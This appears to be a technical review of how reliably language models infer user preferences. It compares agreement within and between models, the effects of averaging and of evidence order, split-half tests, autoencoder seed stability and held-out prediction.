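| Chips and number precision | When the work moves to other machines | Keep the same equipment and settings |
| Model updates | Over weeks or months | Use a dated version or keep a copy of an open model |
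| Added context, such as memories or retrieved files | When software assembles the prompt | Save and reuse the full text that the model received |

A fixed seed, like temperature zero, only hides the variation, so a reliability test should let the seed vary.

### How consistently models apply the same principles

Clifford and colleagues measured how consistently models apply principles from Inverse Constitutional AI (ICAI). They took ten principles written by each of six models and had all six apply all 60 to held-out comparisons from AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM. They also repeated the task with the same model. For each pair of runs, they calculated how often the two agreed on whether a principle applied and, when the principle applied in both, how often they favoured the same reply.

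| | Same model, repeated | Different models | Different models, refined principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the principle applies | 87.0% | 82.8% | 80.9% |
| Which reply it favours | 80.5% | 72.2% | 73.0% |

(The paper's introduction gives 73.0% for the original principles, but its results and tables assign that figure to the refined ones from ICAI+.)

When the same model judged a comparison twice and found both times that a principle applied, it switched which reply it favoured about one time in five.

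The percentages also include agreement by chance, which Clifford and colleagues do not subtract. A rough correction, which is not in their paper, is to assume that votes for A and B are equally common. This is reasonable because they swapped the positions of the replies to balance the data. Two random votes would then agree half of the time, so the chance-corrected values are:

$$\text{same model: }\frac{0.805-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.61\qquad\text{different models: }\frac{0.722-0.5}{1-0.5}=0.44$$

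Both are below 0.667, the minimum that Krippendorff recommends for even tentative conclusions.

The agreement figures are higher for applicability than for direction, but so is chance agreement, because most principles rarely apply. The original principles that Clifford and colleagues selected for their constitutions applied to an average of 17% of held-out comparisons. If each of these 60 principles also applied 17% of the time, chance agreement would be 72%, and the corrected values would be about 0.54 for the same model and 0.39 for different models. When one model judged that a principle applied, another would have agreed only about half of the time. This correction is rougher than the one for direction because some principles applied much more often than others.

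Clifford and colleagues conclude that a substantial part of the disagreement between models comes from real differences in how they interpret the principles. But most of it could be ordinary noise between runs, because a single model disagreed with itself on 19.5% of votes, compared with 27.8% for different models. The gap between these rates is too large to be a sampling accident, so the models probably do differ.

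The correction for attenuation, a standard method in psychology, estimates how much two models would agree without the noise in their votes. When the models are equally noisy, it divides the agreement between models by the agreement between repeated runs of the same model. Here that gives 0.44/0.61 = 0.73, equivalent to a raw agreement of 86%. Two models' usual votes would therefore favour opposite replies in about 14% of comparisons. This assumes that the noise in one run is independent of the noise in any other.

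Agreement also differed widely between models. GPT-5.4-nano, the weakest of the six, agreed with the others on an average of 66% of votes, while the other five agreed with one another on 75%. Refining the principles raised the latter figure to 76.5% but did not improve GPT-5.4-nano's agreement with the others. GPT-5.4-nano also agreed less often with the others about when the longer, refined principles applied. A developer who writes principles with a strong model and applies them with a cheap one may lose more consistency than the overall averages suggest.

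Tamme and colleagues found the same pattern with qualitative codes. In 270 coding runs, eight models applied codebooks to 13,166 passages from 668 workplace interviews at one organisation. When a model applied its own codebooks three times, its average alpha was between 0.76 and 0.92, depending on the model. When different models applied the same codebook, alpha was between 0.66 and 0.72, depending on the set of interviews.

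These values are higher than the corrected figures for ICAI principles. One reason may be that each code came with a definition, exclusions and an example, whereas an ICAI principle is a single short sentence. But the studies used different models, materials and coefficients, so the comparison is weak. Some of the agreement in Tamme and colleagues' study may also come from passages that neither run coded, since the software recorded a passage as uncoded even if a model had merely skipped it.

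Claude Opus 4.8 wrote the shared codebooks, and five of the other seven models applied them slightly more consistently than the codebooks they had written themselves. There is therefore little reason to assume that the model that discovered a preference statement will also apply it most consistently.

The ranking of the models is less certain than the general pattern because their settings differed. In a small test on 60 passages, reducing the amount of reasoning that Gemini 2.5 Pro did raised its alpha from 0.760 to 0.815. Another reason for caution is that *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* ranked eight model variants by how consistently they inferred the structure of prompts and found that the data did not support the full order.

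Some of the reversals in Clifford and colleagues' study may come from near-ties, because their prompt forced the models to vote even when the options were close. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026) used a language model to judge which of two replies would suit simulated users with particular preferences, and allowed ties. It also excluded any judgement that changed when the two replies swapped places. Repeated runs mostly agreed on the remaining pairs, and differed mainly in whether a pair got a clear verdict.

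The study excluded many pairs, however. In one comparison of methods on summaries, between 14% and 29% of judgements depended on the order of the replies, and across the study's summaries another 14% to 35% were ties. High agreement on the remaining pairs is useful, but a developer should publish it with the share of pairs excluded.

### Whether another run or model would discover the same preferences

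Clifford and colleagues also compared constitutions that DeepSeek v3.1 and GPT-4o-mini each derived from PRISM with the same procedure. On 400 held-out comparisons, DeepSeek's constitution predicted 65.7% of the choices correctly and GPT-4o-mini's predicted 66.0%, a difference of one comparison. But the two constitutions have none of their first ten principles in common. DeepSeek's include expressing understanding of the user's concern, embodying a character's traits and describing meals in more detail. GPT-4o-mini's include inviting the user to elaborate, giving practical advice about cash flow and not mentioning previous recipe failures.

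The lists may differ less than they appear to. DeepSeek's list includes a preference for "more detailed meal descriptions", and GPT-4o-mini's includes one for "more detailed cleaning steps". Both could be narrow versions of a general preference for detail, each tied to the comparison it was drawn from. Comparing the votes would not reveal this, because one principle applies to meals and the other to cleaning.

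The matching accuracies are also weaker evidence than they seem. Half of the principles in DeepSeek's constitution applied to at most 2.3% of the training comparisons, and half of those in GPT-4o-mini's applied to at most 6.7%. Each model also made the final predictions from its own constitution and could make up for poor principles with its own judgement, so two irrelevant constitutions might have achieved similar accuracy. Predicting preferences by a majority vote among the principles would be a better test.

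Clifford and colleagues chose this pair of constitutions because their accuracies were so close. The pair is a good counterexample to the idea that an accurate constitution must be the only good explanation of the data, but it can't show how often two models discover different preferences, or whether the model caused the difference. ICAI picks one candidate from each cluster at random, so a second run of DeepSeek might have produced a list that differed from its first as much as the two models' lists differ from each other.

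Tamme and colleagues' study covers far more cases, with 48 codebooks that averaged 15 to 25 codes depending on the model. But here too, no model wrote a codebook for the same set of interviews twice. The material also contains no choices between replies, so the study gives only indirect evidence about preferences.

The models differed in the type of codes they produced as well as the number. They had to mark each code as either a category or a scale with ordered levels, such as low to high satisfaction. For interviews about employee engagement, Claude Haiku 4.5 marked 15 of its 16 codes as scales, while DeepSeek v4-pro marked none of its 27. Models could differ in the same way when inferring preferences. One might record that a person likes brevity and another how much they like it, which would matter when brevity conflicts with something else.

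Findeis and colleagues ran the main experiments in the original 2024 ICAI study with six different seeds and reported the average accuracy and its standard deviation. On AlpacaEval, each seed also selected new training and test comparisons, so the standard deviation combines variation in the data with variation in the model. More importantly, it measures how much the accuracy varied, not how often the same principles came back, and the PRISM example shows that accuracy can stay almost the same while the principles change completely.

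Findeis and colleagues generated constitutions for groups of PRISM participants. One group's constitutions strongly favoured conciseness, while another's were more diverse but often favoured more detailed descriptions. Broad preferences may therefore reappear from run to run while the narrower principles change, although Findeis and colleagues described this pattern informally and did not quantify it.

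They also tested whether one model could use a constitution written by another. They reversed the choices in AlpacaEval and had GPT-4o derive constitutions from them, so that the principles favoured replies people had rejected. Claude models could use the best of these constitutions to predict the reversed choices, with some loss of accuracy. GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance.

Reversing the choices made this a demanding test, because with ordinary choices a model could ignore the constitution, pick the reply it would have picked anyway, and still agree with most people. The Claude models were given the principles, so the experiment tested only whether they could apply them. The team had also selected the constitution that performed best on the training data, so a typical one might transfer less well.

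A proper test of discovery would need to run each of several models several times on the same comparisons. Suppose DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini each wrote five constitutions from PRISM. If DeepSeek's constitutions resembled one another no more than they resembled GPT-4o-mini's, the differences would come mainly from chance, and more runs of DeepSeek would reveal them. If each model's constitutions kept repeating themes particular to that model, a developer would need several models to find the full range of themes.

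### What averaging repairs

Combining several runs is the obvious remedy for noise. Krzemińska, Butkiewicz and Komkowska (2026), in *Can We Trust AI-Inferred User States?*, tested how much this helps. They used 15 recorded calls to a Polish call centre, divided into 552 segments. Three models each scored the segments four times, at a temperature of 0.3, on 213 measures, including the speaker's emotions, engagement and preferred communication style.

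The study uses the intraclass correlation, which compares the differences between segments with the differences between repeated scores for the same segment. It is close to 1 when nearly all of the variation comes from the segments. If a single run has a reliability of $r$, the average of $k$ runs has a reliability of:

$$r_k=\frac{k\,r}{1+(k-1)\,r}$$

With four runs, a single-run reliability of 0.70 becomes 2.8/3.1, or 0.90, which is the study's threshold for "excellent". Averaging therefore moved many measures over the line:

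| Measures with excellent reliability, out of 213 | One run | Average of four runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o audio | 88 | 159 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 46 | 98 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 126 | 156 |
| All three models | 31 | 89 |

A system that adapts while a person is speaking may have time for only one run, so the first column applies. An analyst who studies the calls afterwards can use the second column.

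A newer model was not always more consistent. Gemini 2.5 Flash had far more measures rated excellent than Gemini 2.0 Flash, but it did worse on the personalisation measures, such as how formal or detailed a style the person prefers. For these, the average reliability of a single run fell from 0.98 to 0.85, and the lowest was 0.56. Averaging four runs raised the average reliability to 0.95. Developers should therefore repeat the reliability test when their provider updates the model, even if the new version is better in general.

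For votes, the equivalent of averaging is a majority vote over several runs. How much it helps depends on where the inconsistency lies. Clifford and colleagues' within-model figure of 80.5% could arise in two very different ways:

- In every comparison, each run gives the model's usual vote with a probability of 89%. Two separate majority votes, each over five runs, would then agree about 98% of the time.
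- The model always gives the same vote in 61% of comparisons, and is equally likely to vote either way in the other 39%. A majority vote over five runs would be no more consistent than a single run, because the majority of five coin tosses is just another coin toss.

Real votes probably fall somewhere between these extremes, and the developer can check by looking at how the runs split on each comparison. If most splits are 5–0 or 4–1, a majority vote is a sensible way to remove occasional slips. If many are 3–2, the vote produces a definite answer that might easily have been the opposite. It would be better to record those comparisons as undecided, or to read them to find out why the statement doesn't settle them.

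Majority voting is harder to use in discovery, because the developer first has to decide which statements from different runs describe the same preference. Keeping only preferences that appear in most runs also removes rare ones. If "prefers metric units" appears in two runs out of five, the other three may have missed it because few of the comparisons involve measurements, or the statement may be false. The developer can check by applying the statement to the comparisons and reading those where it supposedly affected the choice.

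### What averaging leaves

Averaging a model's scores over repeated runs makes them more repeatable but doesn't bring them closer to another model's scores. Krzemińska and colleagues checked whether three models gave the same scores on the measures that all three scored with excellent reliability. With single runs, 31 measures met this standard, and all three pairs of models were in near-ideal agreement on only 9 of them (29%). For numerical measures, near-ideal agreement meant that the typical difference was at most 5% of the range of scores. With averaged runs, 89 measures met the reliability standard, and all three pairs were in near-ideal agreement on 19 of them (21%).

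The extra measures were stable enough that averaging repeated runs showed each model's usual score, but these scores often differed between models. Generalizability theory describes this limit, in which running one model more times does not reduce the variation between models.

Combining models helps if they make different mistakes, but they may make the same ones. Alshaikh, Santana and colleagues (2026) had three models sort 116 quotes from software forums into seven codes about psychological safety (whether people feel able to speak up at work). Each model did this ten times with only the codes and rules, and ten times with seven examples per code added. All 60 runs used a temperature of zero, yet the results varied. Without examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human coding (kappa) ranged from 0.36 to 0.47, and the other two models varied about half as much.

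The models' shared errors were much larger than this variation. The human coders had labelled 4 of the 116 quotes "sharing negative feedback". Without examples, two models used that label 19 times and the third used it 21 times. All three also underused "expressing concerns", applying it to 32 to 37 quotes, compared with the human coders' 50. Adding examples reduced the underuse of "expressing concerns" but left the overuse of "sharing negative feedback" largely in place. Because the models erred in the same direction, neither more runs nor a vote among all three would have corrected these errors.

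Ten runs can also make a result look more precise than it is. For Claude Haiku without examples, kappa had a standard deviation of only 0.018 across runs. But every run used the same 116 quotes, and another set might have been easier or harder. By a rough calculation, the error from the choice of quotes is about 0.06, more than three times as large. To measure within-model agreement, a researcher has to compare the labels from one run with those from another, because two runs with similar kappas could match the human coders on different quotes.

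Preference statements could easily suffer from the same kind of shared error. To look for it, a developer can have people apply a statement to a sample of comparisons without seeing the models' votes, then check how often the models and the people judged that it applied and which replies they favoured. Totals alone are not enough. Alshaikh and colleagues divide the number of times a model used a code by the number of times people did, so the ratio could be a perfect 1.00 even if the model had attached the code to entirely different quotes.

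## Reproducibility when the evidence is reordered or resampled

Running a model repeatedly on the same prompt shows only how much its answer varies by chance. The answer may also depend on arbitrary choices made in preparing the prompt, such as which reply to call A, which comparison to put first and when to stop collecting comparisons. If those choices affect the result, a model could give the same preference statement in a hundred runs of one prompt and a different statement when the choices change.

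| Change to the evidence | Should the statement change? |
|---|---|
| Swap which reply is called A | No |
| Shuffle the comparisons within one prompt | No, unless their order was the only sign that the person's taste had changed |
| Change the order in which a running profile receives new evidence | No, if the preference is stable. If it has changed, recent evidence should count for more |
| Draw different comparisons from the same person or dataset | Possibly, because the new comparisons may support a different statement |

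When a researcher swaps the labels on two replies, the recorded choice has to change too. If the person chose a short reply labeled A, that reply becomes B, and leaving the choice at A would reverse the evidence. Gupta (2026), in *A Controlled Audit of Personal AI Memory for Rating Prediction*, deliberately altered evidence in a similar way by shuffling each user's past ratings among the items they had rated. When two models predicted new ratings of coats from the altered histories, their average error on a five-point scale rose by 0.14 and 0.21. For films, the increases were only 0.02 and 0.03, too small to distinguish from zero. A larger error was a good sign in this experiment because it meant that the model had used the link between items and ratings. In a reordering test, however, a changed result is a fault because the evidence stays the same.

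Shuffling the evidence is harmless only if it preserves the information. *LATTE* (2026) describes a reader who wrote poetic, impressionistic book reviews in 2018 and analytical ones about structure and chronology by 2023. A profile that averaged all 18 reviews produced a bland review in neither style. If a researcher shuffled the reviews and removed the dates, no model could work out which style was current. Attaching a date to each item before shuffling prevents this. The shuffled prompt then contains everything the original did, so a systematic difference between the resulting statements must come from the layout.

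### Order within a single prompt

No published experiment seems to have shuffled one person's comparisons, or swapped A and B throughout, and then checked whether a model writes the same preference statements. The closest evidence comes from research on product recommendation. In *Reasoning to Rank*, Zheng, Hong and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, R2Rank, to read a customer's recent history and score 20 products, one of which the customer later chose. They then gave R2Rank and two conventional recommenders shuffled histories from video game customers. A ranking scores 1 if the chosen product comes first, less if it comes lower, and 0 if it is outside the top ten.

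| System | Original order | Mean, shuffled | Standard deviation, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2Rank | 0.598 | 0.596 | 0.085 |
| SASRec | 0.297 | 0.296 | 0.030 |
| BERT4Rec | 0.230 | 0.229 | 0.017 |

R2Rank's results varied much more across orderings than those of the other systems, although the mean hardly moved. Reporting only the mean would therefore hide the effect of order. Chronological order was also not always best. This suggests that the model was reacting to the layout of the history and not just to changes in the customer's taste.

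The spreads differ less as a share of each system's score, at 14% for R2Rank, 10% for SASRec and 7% for BERT4Rec. The comparison also didn't include repeated runs in a fixed order. R2Rank writes out its reasoning before it scores a product, so part of its spread could be ordinary variation between runs. The experiment measured rankings, so it can't show whether the model would have described the customer differently.

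*On Psychology of AI* (2025) tested three chatbots on a task closer to describing a person, using 200 pairs of descriptions. Both descriptions in a pair had the same adjectives, but one began with the positive ones and the other with the negative ones. The chatbots rated each description separately on a scale from 1 to 5. Gemini rated the negative-first version higher in 59% of pairs and the positive-first version higher in 1.5%. ChatGPT (23% against 9.5%) and Claude (17.5% against 5%) also rated the negative-first version higher more often. Random variation would raise the rating of either version about equally often, so the imbalance is good evidence of an order effect even without repeated runs. The adjectives nearest the end seem to have affected the ratings most.

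Preferences may be less sensitive to the order of evidence than other information is. *Memory in the LLM Era* (2026) tested systems that store notes from long series of conversations. Most answered questions better when the relevant evidence came late in the series, but moving the evidence for a preference made little difference. The paper suggests that later information interferes less with memory of lasting traits than with memory of passing details. This is encouraging, but inferring a preference from ten choices may be harder than finding one in a conversation.

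The order of preferences can also matter after a model has inferred them. While developing PROSE, Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues tried sorting the components of each preference description by length before combining them. Performance was on average 11% lower than when they kept the model's original order. Sorting a list of preferences alphabetically may therefore change how an assistant follows it.

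### Profiles updated one example at a time

Many personalisation systems never show the model all of the evidence at once. They keep a running profile and revise it after each interaction. Gröner and Chiou (2026), in *A comparison of human and LLM-simulated participants in a writing style task*, tested a simple version called rolling preferences, in which GPT-4o summarised articles and a user edited the summaries for a particular audience. Each round had three steps:

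1. GPT-4o wrote a summary, with an instruction to "closely follow and strongly emphasize" the current list of preferences.
2. It compared its summary with the user's edited version and listed the preferences that the edits implied.
3. It merged the new list with the old one, combining items that overlapped and keeping the exact wording where possible.

If $P_t$ is the list after round *t*, $e_t$ is the evidence from that round and $M$ is the update, then:

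$$P_t=M(P_{t-1},e_t)$$

The order of two pieces of evidence, *a* and *b*, does not matter if $M(M(P,a),b)=M(M(P,b),a)$, where $M(P,a)$ is the profile $P$ updated with *a*. *Learning from How Users Interpret* (2026) meets this condition because it builds a profile by averaging numerical vectors from four sessions, which gives the same result in any order. When a language model updates a profile by rewriting a list, the order may affect the result.

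The merging prompt contains the two lists but not the edits behind them or the number of edits that support each item. Suppose nine edits have shortened a user's sentences and a tenth lengthens them. The prompt then contains "prefers short sentences" in one list and "prefers long sentences" in the other, with no indication that the first has more support. If the model resolves this conflict wrongly, there are no later edits to correct the mistake. If the lengthening edit had come first, the conflict would have arisen in the second round, and the next eight edits could have corrected a mistake.

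The order also affects what evidence the system collects. Once GPT-4o has learned that a user wants short sentences, its drafts will tend to have them, so the user can edit for something else. If the articles had come in another order, the same user might have made different edits. Replaying a log of old edits in a new order therefore tests the merging step but not the whole system.

Gröner and Chiou shuffled the 20 articles for every simulated run, which stopped any one order from dominating their averages. They did not analyse the effect of order, and comparing their runs would not isolate it, because each run also had new random draws from the model. With simulated users, the summaries improved after a single round and then stopped improving. The list of preferences may still have been changing, since different lists can lead to equally good summaries.

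Another rolling prompt, in *KVUse* (2026), makes old and new evidence even harder to tell apart. The model receives the current profile and the user's latest books, and must write a new profile without mentioning the previous one or the passage of time. At the next update, the profile doesn't show whether "drawn to self help" is based on books the user read last week or years ago.

Whether early or late evidence has more influence on a running profile depends on the model and the prompt. *The Personalization Mirage* (Sun, Zhang and Sheng, 2026) reports a pilot in which models updated a memory of a user over eight rounds. The five models that accumulated inferences fastest removed only 0.4% to 5% of their earlier ones, so a wrong guess in the first round would probably remain in the eighth. Two other models removed 70% to 82%. The pilot had only two invented users, and its prompt included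 an instruction to preserve earlier entries, which may partly explain the low removal rates.

Stronger evidence about grouping comes from a study of memories about how to solve problems, rather than about preferences. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5.4 correct solutions to 19 puzzles it could already solve. When it turned all the solutions into written lessons in one pass, it still solved every puzzle. When it rewrote its lessons after each puzzle, it could solve only about half of them by the tenth round. The solutions were the same in both cases, so the repeated rewriting must have caused the decline.

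Studies that shuffled the order of the evidence found different effects. In *The Past Is Prologue* (2026), how useful a memory was for programming tasks varied noticeably with the order in which the tasks arrived, but varied less when a controller could reject unhelpful updates. In *Beyond Meta-Reasoning* (2026), shuffling mathematical problems changed accuracy by at most 1.34 percentage points. Both studies measured how well the memories worked, so neither shows whether the wording of the memories stayed the same.

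Some designers want order to matter. *Continual Knowledge Updating in LLM Systems* (2026) describes a memory in which associations fade unless new evidence reinforces them, so the same documents produce a different memory if they arrive in a different order. This is reasonable for preferences that change, but developers should choose the rate of fading deliberately. They should also keep the original comparisons, as Zhang and colleagues recommend for agents' experiences, so they can occasionally rebuild the profile from scratch and see how far the running version has drifted.

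### More samples, and checks across samples

A different sample of evidence can change an inferred preference even when the model interprets the evidence perfectly, so it helps to know how much evidence a method needs. In the experiments on PREDICT and PROSE, each simulated user supplied five examples. Both methods improved with more examples, and Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues report that PREDICT gained most from the first one. A large gain there is unsurprising, because the method has no profile of the user before the first example. The gain also doesn't mean that one example is enough for a stable description, because a different first example might have led the method to infer different preferences and still produced a similar gain.

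More evidence does not always help. *Task-Aware Automated User Profile Generation for Recommendation Simulation Using Large Language Models* (2026) found that the best length of history to put directly in a prompt varied by dataset.

PREDICT, like PROSE, checks inferred preferences against the user's other examples and drops those the examples don't support. Aroca-Ouellette and colleagues measured the benefit of this check on a scale where 0% is the performance with no preferences and 100% is the performance with the user's true ones. For PREDICT, checking added 7.0 points in a game of collecting objects, 5.2 for emails and 1.6 for summaries. (The paper's text swaps the email and summary figures, but its table supports the order given here.) For PROSE, it added 1.7 points to writing quality and 1.5 to the similarity between the inferred and true preferences.

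These gains are small compared with their uncertainty. PROSE's writing score rose from 1.02 to 1.07, and each figure has a standard error of at least 0.05. Many of the deleted preferences were irrelevant to later texts or described what the model would have done anyway, which may be why removing them barely changed the writing. The check is more valuable if someone will read the profile, because a preference found in several texts is less likely to describe a quirk of one of them.

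PROSE can also delete a useful inferred preference. One simulated user's true preferences included rhetorical questions, and PROSE inferred "use rhetorical questions sparingly". Only "sparingly" was wrong, but PROSE removed the whole statement because the user's texts contained too many rhetorical questions to fit it.

Splitting compound preferences made PREDICT's results more consistent. For emails, the standard deviation of the writing score across five seeds was 0.10 with splitting and 0.28 without. For summaries, it was 0.06 with splitting and 0.13 without. These are rough estimates because they come from only five seeds. A plausible explanation for the difference is that, without splitting, the method has to keep or discard a compound preference as a whole, even when only part of it is wrong.

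### Comparing order effects with ordinary variation

Researchers often report stability across seeds without varying the step that produces the profile. Mamie and van den Bergh (2026), in *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations*, used six seeds to train a recommender that reads written user profiles, and one of its ranking scores varied by only about 0.001. But every run reused the profiles from the original study, so the result shows that the recommender was stable, not whether a model would write the same profiles again.

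To measure the effect of order, a researcher needs several random orders and several runs of each. Suppose two models read the same 20 comparisons in five random orders, with four runs per order. The table shows how many of the four runs produced "prefers shorter replies" (the numbers are invented for illustration):

| | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 | Order 4 | Order 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
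| Model X | 2 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 13 of 20 |
| Model Y | 4 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 13 of 20 |

Both models produced the statement in 65% of runs, but for different reasons. Two runs agree if both produced the statement or neither did. There are 30 pairs of runs with the same order and 160 pairs with different orders:

| | Agreement, same order | Agreement, different orders |
|---|---|---|
| Model X | 15/30 = 50% | 84/160 = 53% |
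| Model Y | 27/30 = 90% | 72/160 = 45% |

Model X is inconsistent in every order, so a researcher could find out how often it produces the statement by running it more times in any order. Model Y is consistent within each order but not between orders. A researcher who ran it four times in order 1 would get the statement every time and might call it perfectly reliable, while one who used order 2 would never get the statement.

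A permutation test checks whether chance could explain such a gap. The researcher shuffles the 20 results among the five orders many times and recalculates the agreement within orders after each shuffle. For Model Y, about one shuffle in a thousand produces 90% agreement. For Model X, 50% is close to the average across shuffles.

The same design works for whole lists of statements if researchers replace agreement with one of the similarity measures for sets or sentences. To test the effect of the labels A and B as well, they can run each order again with every pair of replies swapped. For a running profile, they can shuffle the batches and compare the final profiles. The test should cover many people, because one person's comparisons may be unusually ambiguous.

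If order turns out to matter, the researcher can combine results from several orders, just as they would combine several models.

### Split halves

Shuffling changes only the order of the evidence, so it can't show whether another sample would have led to the same statements. Collecting a new sample takes time, during which the person's preferences may change. A researcher can avoid this delay by randomly splitting the existing comparisons into two halves and inferring preferences from each.

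Suppose 20 people have made 40 comparisons each, and a model writes a list of preferences from each half of 20. The researcher compares lists on a scale from 0 to 1, again with invented numbers:

| Lists being compared | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| Two runs on the same half | 0.80 |
| Two halves of one person's comparisons | 0.55 |
| Halves from two different people | 0.40 |

The first row shows how much similarity is lost through ordinary variation between runs on the same half. Changing the sample lowers similarity from 0.80 to 0.55. Strangers have a similarity of 0.40, so only the difference between 0.55 and 0.40 reflects anything particular to the person. Correcting for the similarity between strangers, as one would correct for chance agreement, gives 1 − 0.45/0.60 = 0.25 for two halves and 1 − 0.20/0.60 = 0.67 for two runs on the same half. The model infers preferences fairly consistently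 from a given set of comparisons, but 20 comparisons are too few to say much about an individual.

If the first row had been 0.57, changing the sample would have reduced reproducibility by almost nothing beyond the usual noise. In that case, the researcher should combine more runs before asking people for more choices.

Several details can distort the result:

- Comparisons from one conversation should stay in the same half. If a person spent an afternoon asking about one spreadsheet and the split scattered those questions, both lists might mention spreadsheets and look alike for that reason.
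- Both halves need comparisons that could reveal the same preferences, such as pairs of replies that differ in length.
- One random split may be lucky, so the researcher should average over many.

A list inferred from 20 comparisons will usually be less reliable than one inferred from all 40, so the result probably understates the reliability of the full list. The standard correction from psychology assumes that a longer test averages more scores of the same kind, which is doubtful for a list of sentences. A better approach is to repeat the test with 5, 10 and 20 comparisons in each half. If the similarity between halves is still rising at 20, more evidence would probably help.

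### Random seeds and sparse features

Methods based on sparse autoencoders, such as WIMHF, have a similar problem, although they don't write statements from a prompt. Their training starts from random numbers, so a different seed may produce different features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained autoencoders on the internal activity of Llama 3 8B, changing only the seed. Each autoencoder had about 131,000 features, and only 30% were shared across seeds.

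This instability across seeds may be less serious than it sounds. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, estimated how likely each feature was to reappear with a new seed. Reconstructing the data and predicting the model's output depended mostly on the stable features, while the unstable ones mostly responded to rare surface patterns in the text. Some unstable features belonged to groups that reappeared as a whole. One seed might give separate features for length and formatting, while another gives "long and plain" and "long and heavily formatted". Both pairs can describe the same differences between replies, but a researcher who reads only the names would report different preferences. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) similarly warns that autoencoders which behave alike need not have the same features.

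There seems to be no published test of whether features learned from preference data stay the same across random seeds. WIMHF's autoencoder is far smaller and learns from pairs of replies, so the 30% figure may not apply to it. A researcher could test this by training it with several seeds on the same comparisons, and then on random halves of them. They should match features by how strongly their values correlate on a separate set of replies, because matching by name would mix the stability of the features with that of the language model that names them.

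## Why agreement does not show that a statement is true

A model could ignore its evidence and write "prefers clear, helpful replies" about everyone. Its statements would agree perfectly across reruns, shuffled comparisons and new comparisons, but nobody could learn anything about a particular person from them.

The statement that a person likes clear and helpful replies is true of nearly everyone. If the model instead wrote "prefers longer replies" about everyone, it would be just as consistent, but wrong about the person who picked the shorter reply in seven out of nine comparisons. A statement is valid if it is true of the person, not merely repeatable. To be useful, it must also be informative, meaning that it fits this person better than it fits other people.

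Comparing statements about different people shows whether a model writes the same statement about everyone. A model with several stock statements is harder to detect. For example, a model might write "prefers working code" about anyone who asks about programming and "prefers exact quantities" about anyone who asks for recipes. These statements differ between people and stay the same between runs, so Krippendorff's alpha could be close to 1. But the model based them only on the questions, so it would have written the same statements if everyone had made the opposite choices.

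A milder version of the problem appears in real data. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang and colleagues found "helpfulness" in 23.4% of conversations, more than any other of Claude's values. They considered leaving such values out, because developers design every assistant to be helpful, but kept them because they make up a large part of how Claude behaves. That was reasonable for describing Claude, but a label that would suit almost any conversation is little help in telling one from another.

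### What a level of agreement allows

Psychologists often say that reliability limits validity without securing it. For votes, we can calculate the limit. Suppose each comparison has one correct vote, A or B, and a run gives that vote with probability *p*. Two independent runs agree if both are right or both are wrong, so the probability of agreement is:

$$a=p^2+(1-p)^2$$

If *p* is 0.9, *a* is 0.82. But if *p* is 0.1, *a* is also 0.82. Solving for *p* gives the lowest and highest accuracy that a level of agreement allows:

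$$p=\frac{1\pm\sqrt{2a-1}}{2}$$

(If *p* varies between comparisons, the average accuracy lies somewhere between these two values.)

| Agreement between two runs | Lowest possible accuracy | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 68% | 20% | 80% |
| 82% | 10% | 90% |
| 98% | 1% | 99% |
| 100% | 0% | 100% |

When Clifford and colleagues had the same model apply principles twice, the two runs favoured the same reply 80.5% of the time. A single run could then be right in at most 89% of cases, and in theory in as few as 11%. Low agreement therefore rules out high accuracy, but a model can still be inaccurate when its runs usually agree. Accuracy far below 50% is unlikely for most statements, but it could happen if a model consistently read a statement as its opposite, for example by taking "prefers not to be spared the details" to favour the reply with fewer details.

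### Different lists can both be true

For discovery, the calculation above doesn't show that unreliable statements must be false, because it assumes there is one correct answer, and a person can have many preferences.

Suppose someone has ten real preferences and each run reports three of them at random. Two runs will share fewer than one statement on average, and 29% of pairs will share none. The average intersection over union is 0.20, which looks very low even though every statement is true. The disagreement proves only that the lists are incomplete. The two PRISM constitutions that predicted choices equally well with no principle in common may be an example.

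The statistician Leo Breiman used the term "Rashomon effect" for cases where many explanations fit the same data. Findeis and colleagues warn that when many explanations fit the choices of a demographic group, somebody with a prejudice can select the one that supports it. It therefore matters who chooses which explanation to publish, even if every one is partly true.

If one run produces "prefers shorter replies" and another produces "prefers longer replies", at least one of the statements is false or lacks a condition, such as "when asking for recipes". Researchers should count such contradictions separately from omissions, where a statement appears in only one run. They need evidence from outside the runs to find out whether that statement is true.

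### Predicting held-out choices

Held-out choices are better evidence than another run because they come from the person. But the stock answer may also seem to predict them well, because the model can use its own judgement. On AlpacaEval, Findeis and colleagues found that GPT-4o predicted people's choices about as well without a constitution as with one.

The experiment with reversed choices avoids this problem. Without a constitution, GPT-4o matched only 27% of the reversed choices. With a constitution derived from other reversed choices, it matched 66%. In a larger version, with 324 comparisons for training and 324 for testing, the figures were 34% and 61%. The principles must have caused the improvement, since the model's own tendencies favored the original choices.

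For ordinary choices, a developer can report how much better a model performs with a person's statements than with no statements or with another person's. Stock answers would give little improvement over either. Findeis and colleagues ran a similar test with their two Chatbot Arena users and found that neither user's constitution worked well for the other. But a rule as narrow as the one about the Beatles would also fail to transfer to another person.

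In another experiment, the researchers made up the preferences, so they knew the correct rules. One dataset had ten pairs of replies for each of three rules: prefer cats to dogs, green to blue, and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The constitutions often came close to these rules, which is good evidence that the method can find a preference the model doesn't already share. But this task is easier than interpreting real choices, because the researchers built each pair around a single rule.

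Movva and colleagues used AUC to measure how well the features found by WIMHF predict choices. AUC is the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random pair in which reply A won than to a random pair in which reply B won, so guessing gives 0.5. The features averaged 0.672 across datasets, and a reward model trained on the same choices averaged 0.766. A few readable features therefore achieved about two thirds of the reward model's improvement over guessing.

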